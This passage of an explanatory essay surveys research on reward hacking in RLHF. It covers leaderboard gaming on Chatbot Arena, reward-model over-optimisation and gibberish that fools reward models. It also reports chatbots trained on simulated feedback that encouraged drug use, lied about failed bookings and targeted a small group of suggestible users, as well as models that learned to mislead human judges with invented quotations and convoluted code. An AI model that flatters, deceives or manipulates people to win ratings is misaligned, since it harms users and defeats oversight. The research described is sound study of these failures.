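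A version's score contains both the systematic error that voters share and chance error from the limited number of votes. To show the effect of chance, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice without telling the organisers. The two copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

Arena, the organisation that runs the site, objected that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. This is true, but publishing only the best of several scores inflates the result even when the scores differ only by noise. The intervals extended about 21 points either way. If they are 95% intervals, the standard deviation of the chance error is about 11 points. Publishing the better of two identical models would then add 6 points on average, and publishing the best of 27 would add about 21.

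The advantage is larger if the versions really differ. In simulations, Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one case and about 50 from testing twenty in another. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the first gain implies a standard deviation of about 65 points among them and the second about 27. Arena complains that the researchers chose this spread arbitrarily, and the size of the gain depends almost entirely on it. In a test on the real site, two variants of another model scored 1097 and 1059, but the intervals around those scores overlap.

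Arena estimates the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to disappear as new votes come in. If a developer tested more than ten versions in parallel, Arena promised to mark the score as provisional until it has 2,000 fresh votes. It also says its rules allow every developer to test several versions. Many of the critics had a stake in the dispute because they worked at Cohere, a company with models on the leaderboard.

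Fresh votes remove chance error, but not errors that voters share, such as overrating a version for its style. Arena argues that any substantial gain must come from real improvements to the model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best version. That argument holds only to the extent that voters prefer the better answers.

The case of Llama 4 suggests how far developers can go in fitting a model to voters. Meta's announcement of Llama 4 Maverick, quoted by Willison (2025), included a score of 1417 from a different version of the model, which it called an "experimental chat version". In an April 2025 statement that Willison also quotes, Arena's organisers said that Meta had customised this version "to optimize for human preference" and should have made that clearer. Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama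 4 benchmark* points out. When questioned, Meta said that it experiments with many versions and had optimised this one for chat.

The organisers published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder (2025) found that that version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its opponents', with frequent emoticons. The downloadable version came 32nd when it joined the leaderboard, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

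The difference in rank suggests that tuning a model to please voters can raise its score a great deal. We can't tell whether the answers became worse, because none of these reports compares the accuracy of the two versions. Some people may also find a chatty, well-formatted answer more useful. Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It argues that voters choose answers that look impressive over answers that are correct. But it has a commercial interest in other kinds of human evaluation, and the votes its staff disagreed with were not necessarily mistakes.

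Developers can also train on the requests and votes they receive from the site. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, and its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that a language model judges that test, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

A leaderboard can correct for a known weakness in its voters by adding the weakness to the formula. For length, the correction would look like this:

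log-odds of a vote for A = skill of A − skill of B + c × (length of A − length of B)

Fitting this to the votes estimates both each model's skill and c, the effect of length. If voters chose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time, a model that always wrote the longer answer would gain about 70 points on Arena's scale, and the correction would remove that gain.

The method has two weaknesses. It corrects only for features that somebody has thought to measure, so a developer could switch from length and formatting to a confident tone to win votes. It also relies on votes, which don't show why people prefer longer answers. If those answers are longer because they contain more useful information, the correction penalises a real improvement.

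### Why few cases involve human judges

The mistakes exploited in the robot hand and GPT-4o cases were made by people, and the same is probably true of the customised Llama 4. None of the three cases is documented as well as an experiment would be. OpenAI published no counts for the hand and no comparison run for GPT-4o, and the published Llama 4 data include votes but no measure of how good the answers were.

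Such cases may be scarce partly because they are hard to notice. Anyone who watches the boat can see that it isn't racing, but a human judge who makes a mistake is satisfied with the result, so the problem is found only if someone else checks or the judge reconsiders. The company behind GPT-4o recognised what its tests had missed only after releasing the model to hundreds of millions of people. Subtler errors, such as a persuasive argument with a flaw that few readers would spot, could go unreported indefinitely.

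Reports also leave out successes, because a training run in which raters made few serious mistakes gives people little to report. Christiano and colleagues provide some of the missing results. They used human ratings to train policies for eight robot tasks and seven Atari games, and compared them with policies trained on ratings computed from the true score. On the robot tasks, human ratings were usually only slightly less effective. On most of the games they worked about as well or slightly worse, although the policy for Q\*bert never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. So in these fairly simple tasks, rating errors mostly slowed learning rather than causing harmful behavior.

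We can't tell from the collected failures or these successes how often human ratings go wrong in the training of current assistants. Researchers can more easily run controlled comparisons, with and without a particular reward signal, when a language model plays the user.

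## Experiments in which a model stands in for the human evaluator

Human ratings are too slow and expensive for most experiments on this question. Researchers need about 2,500 comparisons to measure how often people prefer a trained policy's answers to the starting policy's with a standard error of one percentage point. Measuring this at twenty points in each of ten training runs would take 500,000 comparisons, or more than 4,000 hours of work at 30 seconds each. The results would show only what people prefer, and researchers would need a second, better set of judges to find out where those people were wrong.

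A model can rate millions of answers at little cost. If researchers define an answer's value as the model's score, they also know every answer's exact value. The drawback is that they are studying the errors of something other than a person.

### Summaries that scored well and read badly

In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) fitted a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters to human comparisons of summaries. They trained policies against this stand-in, using KL penalties of different strengths, and then asked people to judge the results. As the penalty became lighter, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people's preference for the summaries rose at first and then fell. Some summaries from the over-trained policies contained triple question marks and the phrase "pls halp".

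People disliked these summaries, so the reward model had mispredicted their ratings, which is an error in prediction minus rating. The experiment could not detect errors in rating minus value. If a summary had misrepresented the original text in a way that raters didn't notice, both the reward model and the people checking the model could have given the summary a high score.

### A reward model as the gold standard

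In 2022, Gao and colleagues replaced human evaluators with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained for InstructGPT, an early version of GPT-3 that followed instructions. They defined this "gold" model's score as the true value of an answer. The gold model judged 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. They then used each small model to select answers or train policies, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

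The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and the starting policy's gold score is set to zero, these curves fit the results:

best-of-N: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain, and β describes how strongly further optimisation erodes it. Their values differ between the two methods. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right very close to the starting policy, because its slope is infinite there.

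Setting the slopes to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-N, the gold score peaks at 4 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 147 answers, and returns to zero at 16 nats, or the best of about 24 million.

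The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

They attributed α and β to different kinds of error. The small model's score rose roughly in proportion to d, but the gold score rose more slowly from the start. They interpreted this difference as selection for noise, which wastes some of the optimisation but doesn't make answers worse. They thought β came mostly from answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model would keep favouring length even where it no longer helped. In other experiments, they had seen policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

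Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked higher and declined more slowly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that point, more data raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation.

A policy with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the reward model more than one with 1.2 billion. The larger policy improved less because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was about the same. This is some evidence that more capable policies don't exploit their evaluators more, but it comes from only two sizes. The researchers also warned that neither policy was capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model, and that their formulas might fail for one that was.

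A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, although the researchers suspected this result depended on their settings.

They also calculated, without testing it, what would happen if developers stopped several times to collect new comparisons and train a new reward model. If α and β stay the same and k rounds of training cover a total distance d, the final gold score increases by

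βd log k

The new comparisons would come from the same gold model, so they could not correct its mistakes. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it leaves out the gap between what evaluators choose and what they want, as with the robot hand.

### Later tests of the curves

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of more data. Aouad and colleagues supplied one in 2026, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. The best gold score that selection could reach grew with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself. But log M without the square root explained 99.0%, too close to show which of the two is better for that model. For the larger models,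 the square root of log M fitted better when the comparisons contained no noise.

According to their theory, a policy's maximum useful KL divergence grows with log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons would therefore justify only about 2.3 more nats. To test this, they selected from or reweighted 8,192 answers to each question rather than training policies.

Rafailov and colleagues (2024), cited by Aouad and colleagues, found the same rise and fall in methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

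Another approach is to score each answer with several reward models instead of one. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that this reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it. The approach works best when the models make different mistakes, because an answer that exploits one model's mistake will probably get a low score from another. If all the models learned from the same raters to prefer flattery, the combined score will favour it too.

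### Users played by a language model

In the gold-model experiments, the evaluator is right by definition. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) had language models play users who rate a chatbot, and judged separately whether the chatbot's conduct was harmful. This is closer to a person who makes mistakes, because the simulated users can give a high rating to an answer that the researchers consider bad.

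They built four conversational settings. The ratings in the table are averages on a ten-point scale, before and after training in that setting.

| Setting | Simulated user | What the chatbot learned | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants support for a harmful habit, such as drug use or theft | To encourage the habit | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Booking | Asks for a ticket or table, and can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success or cast doubt on the plan | 2.9 | 8.3 |
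| Advice | Is unsure about doing something harmful, and enjoys it if they go ahead | To play down the risks | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| Politics | Asks a question that hints at their own opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion | 6.8 | 9.6 |

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. Another language model had written about 128,000 opening situations, and the simulated user rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. Simulated users were very bad at following instructions to give only occasional feedback, so the researchers ranked the conversations instead. They labelled the top sixteenth "thumbs up" and the bottom sixteenth "thumbs down", discarded the rest, and trained the chatbot on the labelled ones. They then collected new conversations with the updated chatbot and repeated the process. This imitates a company that trains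 on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as OpenAI did for its GPT-4o update.

Within a few rounds the chatbot behaved harmfully in all four settings. In one conversation it told a chef who had survived a heroin overdose that a small dose before a critic's visit was a great idea. In another it encouraged a transplant patient to skip the medication that prevents organ rejection. Google's Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters changed in a similar way.

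Before training, the chatbot behaved well almost everywhere, except in some of the advice conversations. It probably came to give harmful advice gradually, a possibility raised earlier in reply to Turner. In the first round, some sensible replies only had to be slightly more indulgent than others, and the simulated users had to prefer the more indulgent ones. Williams and colleagues suggest that their training method was good at picking up such small differences.

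Some of the learned behaviour carried over to other settings. A chatbot trained only on advice conversations also lied about bookings, and its ratings in the booking setting averaged 7.7, compared with 2.9 for the untrained chatbot.

### Two users in a hundred

Not everyone who talks to a chatbot about an addiction will reward it for encouraging it, so Williams and colleagues also tested the therapy setting with a mix of two groups of simulated users. "Gameable" users rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour, and the others rewarded sound advice. The chatbot could read notes on each user's background and character. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

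The researchers tested one such chatbot with two versions of a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and his wife. When the notes described him as receptive to feedback, the chatbot praised him for recognising the harm he was doing. When they described him as suggestible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should shout at them more.

The average ratings show why training favours this. The untrained chatbot got 4.3 from gameable users and 6.8 from the others. A chatbot trained only with gameable users got 8.6 from them but 1.4 from the others. For a chatbot that had to treat everyone alike, encouraging harm would therefore raise its average rating only if more than 55% of users were gameable. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart can raise its average rating by encouraging harm only with gameable users, however few there are.

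The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users received satisfaction scores of 6.5 from them and 7.1 from the others. Both scores were higher than before training, so a company that looked only at average satisfaction would have seen no sign of a problem.

In further experiments, half the users were gameable. The chatbot learned to tell the two groups apart even when the notes didn't mention suggestibility and the only difference between the groups was whether a user liked red or blue. When there were no notes and the opening messages revealed little or nothing about the user's group, the chatbot had to judge from the conversation. It made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in about 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

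The way the researchers selected conversations may have helped such a small group have this effect. If they ranked all conversations in one pool and took the top sixteenth (6.25%) as positive examples, 2% of users could have supplied almost a third of those examples. Gameable users could also have been over-represented among the negative examples early on, because they gave sensible advice low ratings. Real users also rarely leave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, but a small group of them would have this much influence only if its members were unusually likely to leave one.

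The experiment also gives a little evidence on whether the trained chatbot aims at ratings. When it could write out its reasoning before replying, it sometimes appeared to be planning to manipulate the user, but more often it argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. This evidence is weak because a chatbot that had simply acquired a tendency to give such advice might reason in the same way. What a model writes may also not reflect how it reaches its answer.

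### Harmlessness data, filters and standard tests

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to add examples from public collections of harmless and harmful answers to the training data. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when these examples made up 75% of the data.

They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, flag harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. Most versions removed the flagged conversations, and one used them as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best, and harmful behaviour remained.

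In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. One user wanted a film festival pass but worried that reading subtitles would be tiring. After the booking tool failed, a chatbot trained without the filter claimed to have found the event and quoted a price. A chatbot trained with the filter agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer first. The filter's instructions counted hiding an error as deception, but it often missed this kind of steering. The filter was a second imperfect evaluator, and training reinforced the behaviour it failed to catch.

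Filtering failed for a different reason in the therapy and politics settings. The filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that remained. If slightly worse replies consistently get higher ratings than slightly better ones, a model can apparently learn to give replies much worse than any it was rewarded for.

Two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language mostly failed to detect the change. One sycophancy test measures how much a model's answers to quiz questions change when the user suggests an answer. The other measures how much its comments on a piece of work change when the user gives an opinion of it.

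| Chatbot | Sycophancy, quiz answers | Sycophancy, comments | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, with harmlessness data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The chatbot that targeted 2% of users looked no worse on the tests than the original, because none of the test questions came with the notes describing a gameable user that would have triggered the behaviour. The chatbot trained with harmlessness data looked the safest of the four, although it still encouraged harmful habits. The tests measure real tendencies, but a good score is weak evidence of how a model treats a particular group of people.

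### High scores for gibberish

Reward models can also make errors that no human rater would make. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to search for meaningless text that scores highly on two publicly available reward models, each with about 8 billion parameters. One had ranked first on a public benchmark of reward models. The researchers ran two versions of the search on each reward model. They tested the resulting text on 100 requests, with eight responses to each, and compared the scores with those of answers written by GPT-5.

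| Text | Average score, Llama-based reward model | Average score, Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| Random strings | −3.4 | −7.9 |
| Gibberish from the first search | 33.6 | 16.9 |
| Gibberish from the second search | 43.8 | 14.8 |

Between 93% and 100% of the gibberish responses outscored GPT-5's answer to the same request. One request was for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, and the high-scoring response consisted of programming terms and fragments of several languages. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the largest score gap in the table implies odds of more than 200 billion to one that a person would prefer the gibberish.

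Zhang and colleagues didn't ask anyone to rate the text, but we can safely assume that people would reject it. Almost all of the error is therefore the difference between the predicted rating and the rating people would give. Another result also suggests that the high scores come from a quirk of the network rather than a preference learned from people. In one of the searches, the first seven-eighths of each response scored about 7 on average, well below GPT-5's answers, while the complete responses scored above 30.

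Random strings scored badly, so the reward models don't overrate unfamiliar text in general, but the search found rare exceptions. These exceptions make the earlier evidence from Kwa and colleagues less reassuring, because a longer search by reinforcement learning might have found extreme scores that theirs missed.

The result doesn't show that ordinary training would produce gibberish. Zhang and colleagues used no KL penalty, and their search began with meaningless text because they scrambled the policy's words before scoring them. A chatbot in ordinary training begins with readable answers and would have to pass through many low-scoring ones before reaching gibberish.

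To find out where an error comes from, researchers can show an answer that the reward model overrated to the kind of people who supplied the comparisons. If they reject it, the reward model has mispredicted their judgment, as with the gibberish and the over-trained summaries. If they approve of it but better-informed judges don't, the reward model has learned the raters' mistake. Some errors have both sources. For example, raters may mildly prefer long answers, and the reward model may give high scores to answers so long that those raters would find them tedious.

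More comparisons, larger reward models and fresh feedback correct a reward model's mispredictions of the evaluator's ratings, but not the mistakes it inherits from the evaluator. Zhang and colleagues blur this distinction when they cite Gao and colleagues for the claim that over-optimisation gets worse with larger reward models and more data. Gao and colleagues found that both reduced over-optimisation, in an experiment whose gold model could not make mistakes.

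### What the simulated users were told to like

These experiments are good evidence that a policy will often learn a behaviour in training if the evaluator reliably overrates it and the policy can reach it in small steps that each raise the score. This happened with both learned reward models and simulated users, and it didn't require a large or sophisticated policy.

Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions for the simulated users, and so decided what those users would overrate. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many real people would give a thumbs up to a chatbot that encouraged them to steal. Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter even if only a small minority would. This is reasonable, but the chatbot must also be able to recognise that minority from the information it has about its users, and the minority must give enough feedback to affect training. Paid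 annotators are harder to target, because the model usually has no information about them.

The settings also favoured harmful behaviour in ways that real life might not. The booking tool always failed, and users who took harmful advice always enjoyed the result. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, so no user came back to complain after finding no reservation at the restaurant. In exploratory runs of up to ten turns, training became unstable and the behaviour didn't get significantly worse.

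Other simplifications could make the problem look smaller than it is. Williams and colleagues expect better training methods to find more effective manipulation than theirs did. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold model and the small reward models were all versions of GPT-3, so they may have shared weaknesses. The gold model would have scored an answer that exploited a shared weakness as a real improvement.

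Williams and colleagues did not test their results on real users, because doing so would have been expensive and would have meant repeatedly giving people with addictions a chatbot that was learning to encourage those addictions. They point instead to the experiment by Wen and colleagues, who trained models on less sensitive tasks and had people judge the answers.

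## Experiments with human judges

Wen and colleagues ran the most direct test of the argument on real people. Their results are easier to interpret alongside some simpler studies that only measured which answers people overrate, without training a model on the ratings. The two features most suspected of inflating ratings are agreement with the user and a confident tone.

### Agreement with the user

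In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of crowd-workers' choices between answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts people's choices from these features. It predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

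No single feature changed the probability of choosing an answer by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. People also favoured truthful answers.

Even a preference this small can matter under strong optimisation pressure. A 56% chance of choosing the agreeing answer corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24, which would raise agreement with false beliefs from 30% to 35% at optimisation strength 1 and to 83% at strength 10. This assumes that judges do not penalise agreeing answers for being untruthful, but the crowd-workers did penalise untruthfulness.

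Agreeing with a user is an error only when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study of three collections of human comparisons. They had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and score how strongly each answer agreed with it. In a check on 299 examples, the model's judgment of whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched the researchers' majority judgment 92% of the time.

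Each gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. In the remaining comparisons, the two answers were equally agreeable.

| Collection | Who made the choices | Gap overall | Gap on valid factual claims | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd-workers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
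| Chatbot Arena | Visitors with their own requests | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

When the two answers differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was for agreement with valid claims, which is what designers want. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter because they generally like agreement. They add that even when annotators choose well, a reward model could still learn that agreement is good in general if most of the claims in its training data are valid.

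The most worrying result is the large gap on invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena. Voters there judge answers to their own requests, whereas HH-RLHF's crowd-workers only play the part of a user. The difference fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that sycophancy gets worse when the person who wrote the prompt also grades the answers. But the collections also differ in topic and in the models that wrote the answers.

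### Corrections and convincing falsehoods

Sharma and colleagues also tested people on 266 misconceptions, about half from existing sources and the rest suggested by GPT-4. In each test, a user states a misconception and asks for a comment. One answer explains why the user is wrong, and the other agrees convincingly. To make the false answers as persuasive as possible, the researchers told a model to be sycophantic, generated 4,096 answers for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowd-workers then compared each pair without internet access.

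The crowd-workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. When they chose the false answer, they either shared the misconception or couldn't tell which answer was right. A wish to be flattered can't explain these mistakes, because the workers were not the users being corrected. When raters are more often wrong than right, taking a majority vote increases the error rate. For example, if each of five raters independently chooses the false answer 60% of the time, the majority chooses it 68% of the time.

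The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 made similar mistakes, scoring the false answer higher than the explained correction 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. It probably learned these mistakes from its raters, because it was trained partly on human comparisons and people made the same kind of mistake on the same pairs.

The researchers then used this reward model to select from 4,096 answers by the model they had told to be sycophantic. Selection made the answers more truthful overall, but on the hardest misconceptions the selected answer was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. A perfect judge with the same answers would have selected a sycophantic one about 25% of the time, because in those cases no truthful answer was available. So for about half of the hardest misconceptions, the reward model passed over a truthful answer. It did better when the conversation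 included a request for truthful answers, which suggests that not all of its mistakes came from a lack of factual knowledge.

This is good evidence for premise 2, that some human ratings are systematically too high. It is weaker evidence for the learning claim, because the researchers had asked for the false answers. The effects of ordinary optimisation were mixed. Selecting answers from a model without the sycophantic instructions made the chosen answers less likely to repeat users' mistakes. Some forms of sycophancy increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, but they were already present when it began.

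### A confident tone

A rater who can't check a fact may rely on how confidently an answer states it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) tested this by giving models hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. One group of crowd-workers rated the overall quality of the answers, and a second group marked specific errors. For comparison, the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

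Crowd-workers missed more factual errors when answers sounded confident. The table gives, in percentage points, the share of answers in which the researchers found an error minus the share in which the crowd-workers did. "Inconsistency" means an answer misrepresented something in the request.

| Tone | Shortfall in factual errors | Shortfall in inconsistencies |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5.3 | 7.9 |
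| No instruction | 16.2 | 10.6 |
| Assertive | 22.3 | 16.9 |

Crowd-workers even ranked two of the groups in the wrong order, finding more factual errors in the cautious answers than in those written with no instruction about tone. The researchers found fewer errors in the cautious answers, which tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own marks are not a neutral standard. They also left out refusals, which made up 24% of the cautious answers and 3.5% of those with no instruction about tone. They say that including refusals would not significantly change the conclusions.

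Overall quality ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive an answer seemed. This doesn't show how much people overrate assertiveness, because better answers may also be more confident. In an earlier part of the study, factual errors lowered the overall rating much less than a refusal did. A policy trained on such ratings therefore gains more from attempting an answer than it loses by getting a fact wrong.

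Crowd-workers let their general impression of an answer affect their marks for particular errors. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed them an answer that a model had written for a different request. The workers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but also as less factual, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. Asking raters to grade accuracy separately may therefore not stop style from affecting their accuracy grades.

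Hosking and colleagues also looked for signs that training makes models more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. They call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in many ways besides RLHF. The model they found most "humble" was made by Cohere, where two of the three researchers worked.

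### Swapped choices

Some preferences may be too weak for raters to remember. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted a classic psychology experiment in which people choose between two faces and then explain their choice while looking at the one they rejected. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of short answers from HH-RLHF. After ten of these comparisons, they were asked on a new page to explain their choice. Six of these pages showed the answer they had chosen, and four showed the rejected answer under a heading that identified it as their choice.

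Participants did not object in 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that connected Lucifer's title of "morning star" with the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

People may have noticed more than they reported. Eleven participants objected at least once, and another nine described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Some may have assumed that the website had made a mistake or that they had clicked the wrong button.

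People gave reasons as readily for choices they hadn't made as for choices they had, so a rater's explanation is poor evidence that they thought about the recorded choice. The experiment doesn't show that 91% of human ratings, or any of them, are wrong, because the swap came after the choice. An ordinary training process would have recorded the answer that the person preferred.

The participants' choices matched the labels already in the collection only 56% of the time. If most disagreements are random, they would average out over enough data, but they could still contribute to a systematic error in the reward model. When Wu reversed 30% of the labels at random, the correlation between the reward models' scores and length rose from 0.16 to 0.29. Length may be one of the few patterns that a model can still learn from very noisy comparisons.

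### Before and after training

Wen and colleagues compared judges' mistakes before and after the model was trained, which none of the studies above did. They used two tasks and checked the judgments against correct answers that the judges didn't see.

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers, one right and one wrong, and wrote an argument for its choice. The second task used APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Each problem had 34 official tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

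The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters on three rewards. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on human verdicts on arguments of this kind and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. A pilot study had found that people usually judged a program by writing two or three simple tests, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest official tests and 0 otherwise. This reward's correlation with a judge's verdict was 0.59, slightly lower than the 0.63 between two judges.

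The judges were 35 experienced readers hired online and ten engineering and computer science students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups were paid more for correct judgments. The judges assessed outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing whether each came from the model before or after training, and no judge saw the same question twice. An output counted as approved if the judge was more than 50% confident that it was correct.

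The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that judges approved. The researchers calculated it only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so that a change in the difficulty of its mistakes would not distort the comparison.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, learned from verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
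| Reading, learned from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness hardly improved in any of the three. After the models were trained on the first reward, judges were wrong more than half the time.

Between 71% and 90% of judges, depending on the reward, made more errors after the model was trained, so a few unusually gullible judges don't explain the result. The judges also tried just as hard. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

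In a further run, Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead. The models produced more correct outputs, and their wrong outputs misled judges far less often. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

The trained models misled judges in different ways on the two tasks. On the reading task, both the original and the trained model invented evidence, but the original's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. The trained model invented more plausible quotations and statistics, and it no longer switched from defending one answer to defending the other. On the programming task, the trained model wrote code so convoluted that judges had to rely on their own tests. Its wrong programs sometimes passed all three to five of a judge's tests, even though the judge wrote those tests after training ended.

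Training used neither the judges' own tests nor their verdicts in the final study, so what the models learned from the training reward carried over to real people. This is stronger evidence than the experiments with simulated users, whose preferences the researchers had set.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether the model aimed to deceive. The researchers tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity and had worked very well on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. On their own trained model, it did little better than chance. The model may not have represented its wrong programs as deceptive, or the detector may have measured the wrong signal.

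### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll originally set out to build on this work in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). When they reran the reading experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward, they reproduced the published pattern of rising reward and slightly falling accuracy. But they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

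They traced this to two features of the code that the paper had not mentioned. First, the reward model scored each argument using only the question and the two possible answers, without the story, so it couldn't reward correctness except by guessing. Second, the code cut the policy's input to a few hundred tokens, so the policy received only the opening of the story. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened stories and classified 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to settle the question.

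Under these conditions, the policy could rarely work out the right answer and the reward model could rarely recognise it, but training could still make arguments sound more convincing. The experiment had removed most of the honest successes in the first section's table of four answers, leaving the policy with convincing and unconvincing guesses.

Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story. This required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, while in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. The reward rose too, so the policy was no longer gaining reward without becoming more accurate.

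In another run, they kept the new model and instructions but removed the full stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the story. They had defined reward hacking as accuracy falling while the reward rose. That didn't happen in this run, so the new model or the new instructions must have removed the reward hacking seen in the original result. They didn't test which. The new instructions described a system that marks whether quotations come from the story, which may have made invented quotations less useful.

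Wen and colleagues replied that they had designed the reward with these weaknesses to imitate human supervisors who don't have time to check a long article. They pointed out that they had never told the model to deceive anyone or directly rewarded it for doing so. They also said that popular training software often shortens inputs and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

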